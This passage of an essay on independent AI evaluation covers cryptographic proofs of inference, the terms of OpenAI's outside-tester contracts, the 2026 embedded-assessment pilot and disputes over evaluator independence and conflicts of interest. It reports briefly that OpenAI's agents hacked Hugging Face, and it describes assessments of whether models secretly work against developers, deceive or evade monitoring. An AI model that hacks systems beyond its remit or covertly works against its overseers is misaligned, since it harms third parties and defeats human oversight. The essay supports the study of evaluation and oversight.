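Length is a bigger obstacle. Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve works in windows of 1,024. But gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, and the institutes' joint hacking tests allowed 2.5 million per attempt. Storage requirements also grow with the size of the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a version for commercial services, needs about 32 bytes per parameter, or 51 terabytes for a model the size of V4 Pro.

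The whole-number version of a model can also behave differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in one test. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two points of the originals on MMLU and GSM8K. An opponent should ask for the scores of both the original and the whole-number version, because the proof applies only to the latter.

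A faster method seals a record of the whole computation and then opens a random part of it, as with the sealed questions. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), sealing the record took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. But each check reveals some of the weights and can miss a false step in the part that stays sealed.

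None of these proofs hides the questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them. An evaluator who wants to keep using a secret test needs an enclave or a custodian.

### A proven score can still be misleading

These methods can show only that someone ran a particular computation or left a file unchanged. If Singapore had tested Llama in an enclave, the chip would have attested the first GSM8K score even though it was faulty. A proof would likewise confirm both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, but it would not show which set-up was fair or whether the test measures general intelligence.

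An opponent who suspects poor elicitation needs to try a different set-up, which an enclave can make easier. Each side could upload its own prompts and scaffold, and the enclave could run both on the same sealed questions without showing either side the other's work. If the opponent's set-up scores higher than the evaluator's, the evaluator can't blame different questions or a different version of the model.

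## Who pays AI evaluators and who decides what they publish

Sealed questions and secure hardware can prove that a test ran as described, but not that the company picked a fair evaluator or let it publish what it found. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is overstated, because government institutes also test models, though it is in doubt whether the US institute, CAISI, is free to publish its results.

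The choice of evaluator can change a result even if every evaluator is honest and nobody breaks a rule. Suppose ten competent teams each tested a model for a dangerous ability, and their scores had a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest of ten such scores is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations, or 6 points, below the mean. A company that could guess from past work which team would report the lowest score could hire that team and get that lower result. Its guess would be imperfect, so the real shift would be smaller.

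### OpenAI's terms in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. OpenAI offered every tester compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models, and some declined. No compensation depended on the results.

Under the contract, a tester needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on the work. The tester's own work was confidential, as was any output from a model still unreleased when the tester wanted to publish. The contract's terms were also confidential, so a tester needed permission even to tell readers what restrictions it had accepted.

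OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. METR (2025) disclosed one such edit in its review of OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. OpenAI asked METR to remove a mention of differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, because drafts are confidential. The edit was small and didn't change METR's conclusions, but a sceptic would have wanted to read the deleted passage, which was about how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice to set clear criteria for its danger thresholds.

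For gpt-oss, METR and other outsiders reviewed OpenAI's methods and results instead of running the tests themselves. OpenAI argued that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the tests. Reviewers can find a weak method this way, but they don't produce a second set of results for an opponent to use.

### Evaluators inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. They open their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions.

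After the incident, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as its employees. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". These "embedded" evaluators would resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the terms.

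| Assessor | What it will assess | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Work alongside OpenAI's researchers, using Goodfire's own software |
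| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected internal tests and past transcripts |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Most of this work is about how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, not what they can do, but an opponent would ask the same questions about the terms if the assessors were measuring capabilities.

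Apollo planned to send six people for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce intends to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is examining. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring systems again.

Goodfire's role is the least like an independent check. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

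Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of who pays and who makes the decisions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest risks. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

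### What the assessors can publish

The pilot gives evaluators more freedom than the 2025 contracts did.

| | 2025 contract excerpts | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the text | OpenAI approves publications in writing | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Terms of the agreement | Confidential | Apollo and Transluce can describe them |
| Unreleased models | Results are confidential unless OpenAI agrees | Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
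| Unfavourable findings | No stated protection | OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |

The restriction on internal models keeps some of the most useful evidence out of Transluce's public report. Transluce will test at least one model that the public can't use, so outsiders won't be able to repeat those tests. The complete report, including the results of those tests, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

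Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly and describes it as independent, but a hostile party would probably still see it as part of OpenAI. By contrast, when Medtronic paid for reviews of its bone-growth product, Yale chose the reviewers and passed their questions to the company.

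The right to describe these limits is an improvement. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential. These rights let readers see where evidence is missing, but not what it would have shown.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a disputed capability score. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after two months, so by the time a delayed report came out, the company could say that it described an old model.

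### The argument over "employee-like" access

Critics objected to the pilot within days. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

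These rules matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. An engineer may know that a test ran with the wrong settings, for example, but has less reason to say so if the company will hear about the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

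The assessors don't claim to have the access Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside testers need the same access as employees, partly because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release. Two months later, Apollo accepted less access than employees have.

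By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the assessment's scope to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Nightingale said the access was too narrow to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

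The two statements may be compatible, because Chen was talking about initial access and Meinke about the full scope. But OpenAI had announced that even the first stage would cover "selected public and unreleased models". If Apollo gets only part of one model's training, OpenAI will not have provided what it announced. The word "selected" also lets OpenAI choose which models to include. Psychologists who set up adversarial collaborations try to settle such details in writing before the work starts.

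The public argument was possible partly because Apollo had negotiated the right to discuss its conditions. The same complaint might have broken the contract under the confidentiality terms in the 2025 excerpts.

### AEF-1, a standard for independence

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations. It includes a checklist that evaluators fill in about themselves. Transluce is one of OpenAI's four assessors. According to its *Governance* page, it also founded and chairs the Forum, so it helped to set the standard it will report against.

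The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes its main clauses on independence in a critical blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026):

- **Control (section 2.2).** The company whose system is under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Conflicts of interest (section 2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.
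- **Shareholdings (section 2.4(3)).** The evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in it.
- **Employment (section 2.4(5)).** The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the tested company or a direct competitor.

Only the first of these forbids anything. The others require disclosure and leave readers to judge how much a conflict matters.

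In September 2026, the Forum asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The signatories want companies to use evaluators that they don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and that keep full editorial control. They also want each company to embed several organisations and encourage them to publish their disagreements.

OpenAI's pilot meets some of these conditions. It has four assessors, but they are examining different things, so their reports will show little about how much two evaluators would differ on the same question. Transluce also lacks full editorial control, because OpenAI can ask for redactions and block publication of results on internal models.

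### Bak-Coleman's objections

In his first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that many of the Forum's members grew with money from the effective altruism movement, whose donors fund work on catastrophic risks from AI, and that people move between these groups, their funders and the AI companies. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser at Transluce. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which he criticized in detail in his second post on 3 December. It isn't clear whether the Forum has answered the second post.

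Bak-Coleman first objects that AEF-1's employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at the same time. Someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites a former OpenAI consultant who later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating an OpenAI model, and a former OpenAI employee who was credited in a METR report evaluating the company. The METR report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

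A longer look-back period would not have to exclude these people. PNAS asks authors only to disclose conflicts of interest, and few researchers understand a company's systems well without having worked for an AI company. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot also have a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which are usually waiting periods before someone can change sides.

The next objection is that the control clause names only the company under test, so a competitor such as Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaking it. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it, but could still carry out the assessment. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that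 write their guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations that affect it.

A competitor's stake in an evaluator should worry readers more when the findings are negative. If an evaluator partly owned by Anthropic criticises OpenAI, OpenAI can attribute the criticism to Anthropic's stake. But a sceptic has more reason to believe that evaluator when it confirms OpenAI's claims than if OpenAI had been the investor.

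Bak-Coleman illustrates several other gaps with an invented family. A man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still runs the company, and starts an evaluation group. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluation group. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a much better-paid job. He also fears that he won't be invited to do the next evaluation if his report is critical. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these conflicts, including the father's stake in the company.

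An honest evaluator might still disclose the job offer and the father's investment, because section 2.4 covers potential conflicts in general. But an evaluator can answer every question on the checklist truthfully and still leave out the conflict that matters. Adding questions about recent jobs, pending offers and donors' investments would fix much of this problem.

An evaluator that needs a company's permission for future access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Disclosure can't fix this, because the incentive is already widely known. In OpenAI's pilot, for example, Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027 but has not yet agreed the details. Apollo's public complaint shows that evaluators don't always keep quiet, but nobody can know how many complaints others have withheld.

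In Bak-Coleman's cases, readers would have lacked information they needed to judge the risk that a conflict of interest had changed a finding, though none of the cases shows that one did.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In early November 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This is closer to a capability question than most of OpenAI's pilot. NPR reports that the findings raised concern about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI without people, and that some people called for new regulation.

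One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, and Bak-Coleman uses the case to show that the question is too narrow. As evidence, he links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have gone beyond the checklist by telling readers about the talks.

Such a conflict could have pushed the result in either direction. A finding that AI greatly speeds up Anthropic's research might attract investors, but it might also attract regulators. So a reader who knows about the job talks can't tell whether to adjust the estimate up or down. A second team with no ties to Anthropic could examine the same evidence if it had the same access.

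### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival companies can also act as evaluators. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards switched off, and both published the results. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that the companies wanted to find blind spots in their own testing.

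This arrangement avoids some of the problems with hired evaluators. Neither company needed the other's money, and each had engineers who could spot a poor test. Each was also giving and receiving access at the same time, which gave it a reason to treat the other fairly. The American and Soviet teams that measured each other's nuclear tests were in a similar position.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* summarises Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and some of the results went against Anthropic's interest. OpenAI's o3 model behaved better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in most respects, while GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models raised more concerns than comparable Claude models. The good result for o3 is more persuasive because Anthropic had nothing to gain from it. The criticism of the other models may be just as accurate, but a sceptic would want someone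 else to repeat the tests.

The exercise measured how models tend to behave, not what they can do. The companies also used different tests, so it doesn't show whether they would have got the same score on the same test. Another reason for comparing notes, according to Anthropic as quoted by VentureBeat, is that designing such scenarios involves too many choices for any single team to explore them all.

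A critic of the whole industry would also have reason to doubt mutual testing, because both companies benefit if the public believes that AI companies can check one another without government regulation. The critic would have more reason to trust the results if someone outside the industry had chosen the tests.

### Separating the money from the choice

Several proposals would weaken the link between a company and its evaluator. One, published in Tech Policy Press, would have AI companies pay into a shared assessment fund, because philanthropic funding has been unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum, the large AI companies' industry body, would help start the fund.

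With a pooled fund, an evaluator would not depend on the one company it was testing. That might satisfy a rival company, which would have paid into the same fund. It would be less likely to satisfy a critic or a foreign government if an industry body chose the evaluators. A regulator and industry jointly funded the Health Effects Institute, but a panel of experts chose the reanalysts. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, which is closer to that model.

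Evaluators with a legal right of access could publish a critical report without fear of losing future invitations. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models through their ordinary interfaces and "further appropriate technical means". More detailed draft rules from April 2026 would include the model's weights, the systems that run it, and every level of access the company gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that supports the change. The right would belong to evaluators working under the Commission's powers, so it would not directly help an independent critic or a Chinese institute.

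Readers also need a way to tell a brief visit from a thorough audit. AVERI, the auditing non-profit that took part in Google's secure-hardware test, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in its founding framework. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the framework has 47 co-authors and that AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

The lowest level, AAL-1, is an audit of a system over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A hostile party suspects the company might do this, so only the upper levels address its main worry. Transluce's pilot, a six-week review of tests and records that OpenAI selected, is much closer to AAL-1. Labeling each audit with its level would at least stop OpenAI from presenting the pilot as a stronger audit than it was, or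 a critic from dismissing a longer audit as a brief one.

### Do companies listen, and do sceptics believe the reports?

At least one company has acted on outside advice. After the gpt-oss review, OpenAI changed its final testing process, published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. An opponent can use that record to check whether the company rejected the recommendations that would have been most burdensome to follow.

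But OpenAI had invited those reviewers, and this is its own account of how it responded. One case also can't show how often companies act on advice they didn't want.

Nobody seems to have measured whether sceptics believe reports produced under any of these arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum lists building confidence in safety claims among the purposes of outside assessments, but a company can't tell whether an assessment has built that confidence without asking people who doubted the claim beforehand. The reactions to OpenAI's pilot come from commentators and safety groups who chose to speak up, and most of them judged the terms while the assessments were still at an early stage.
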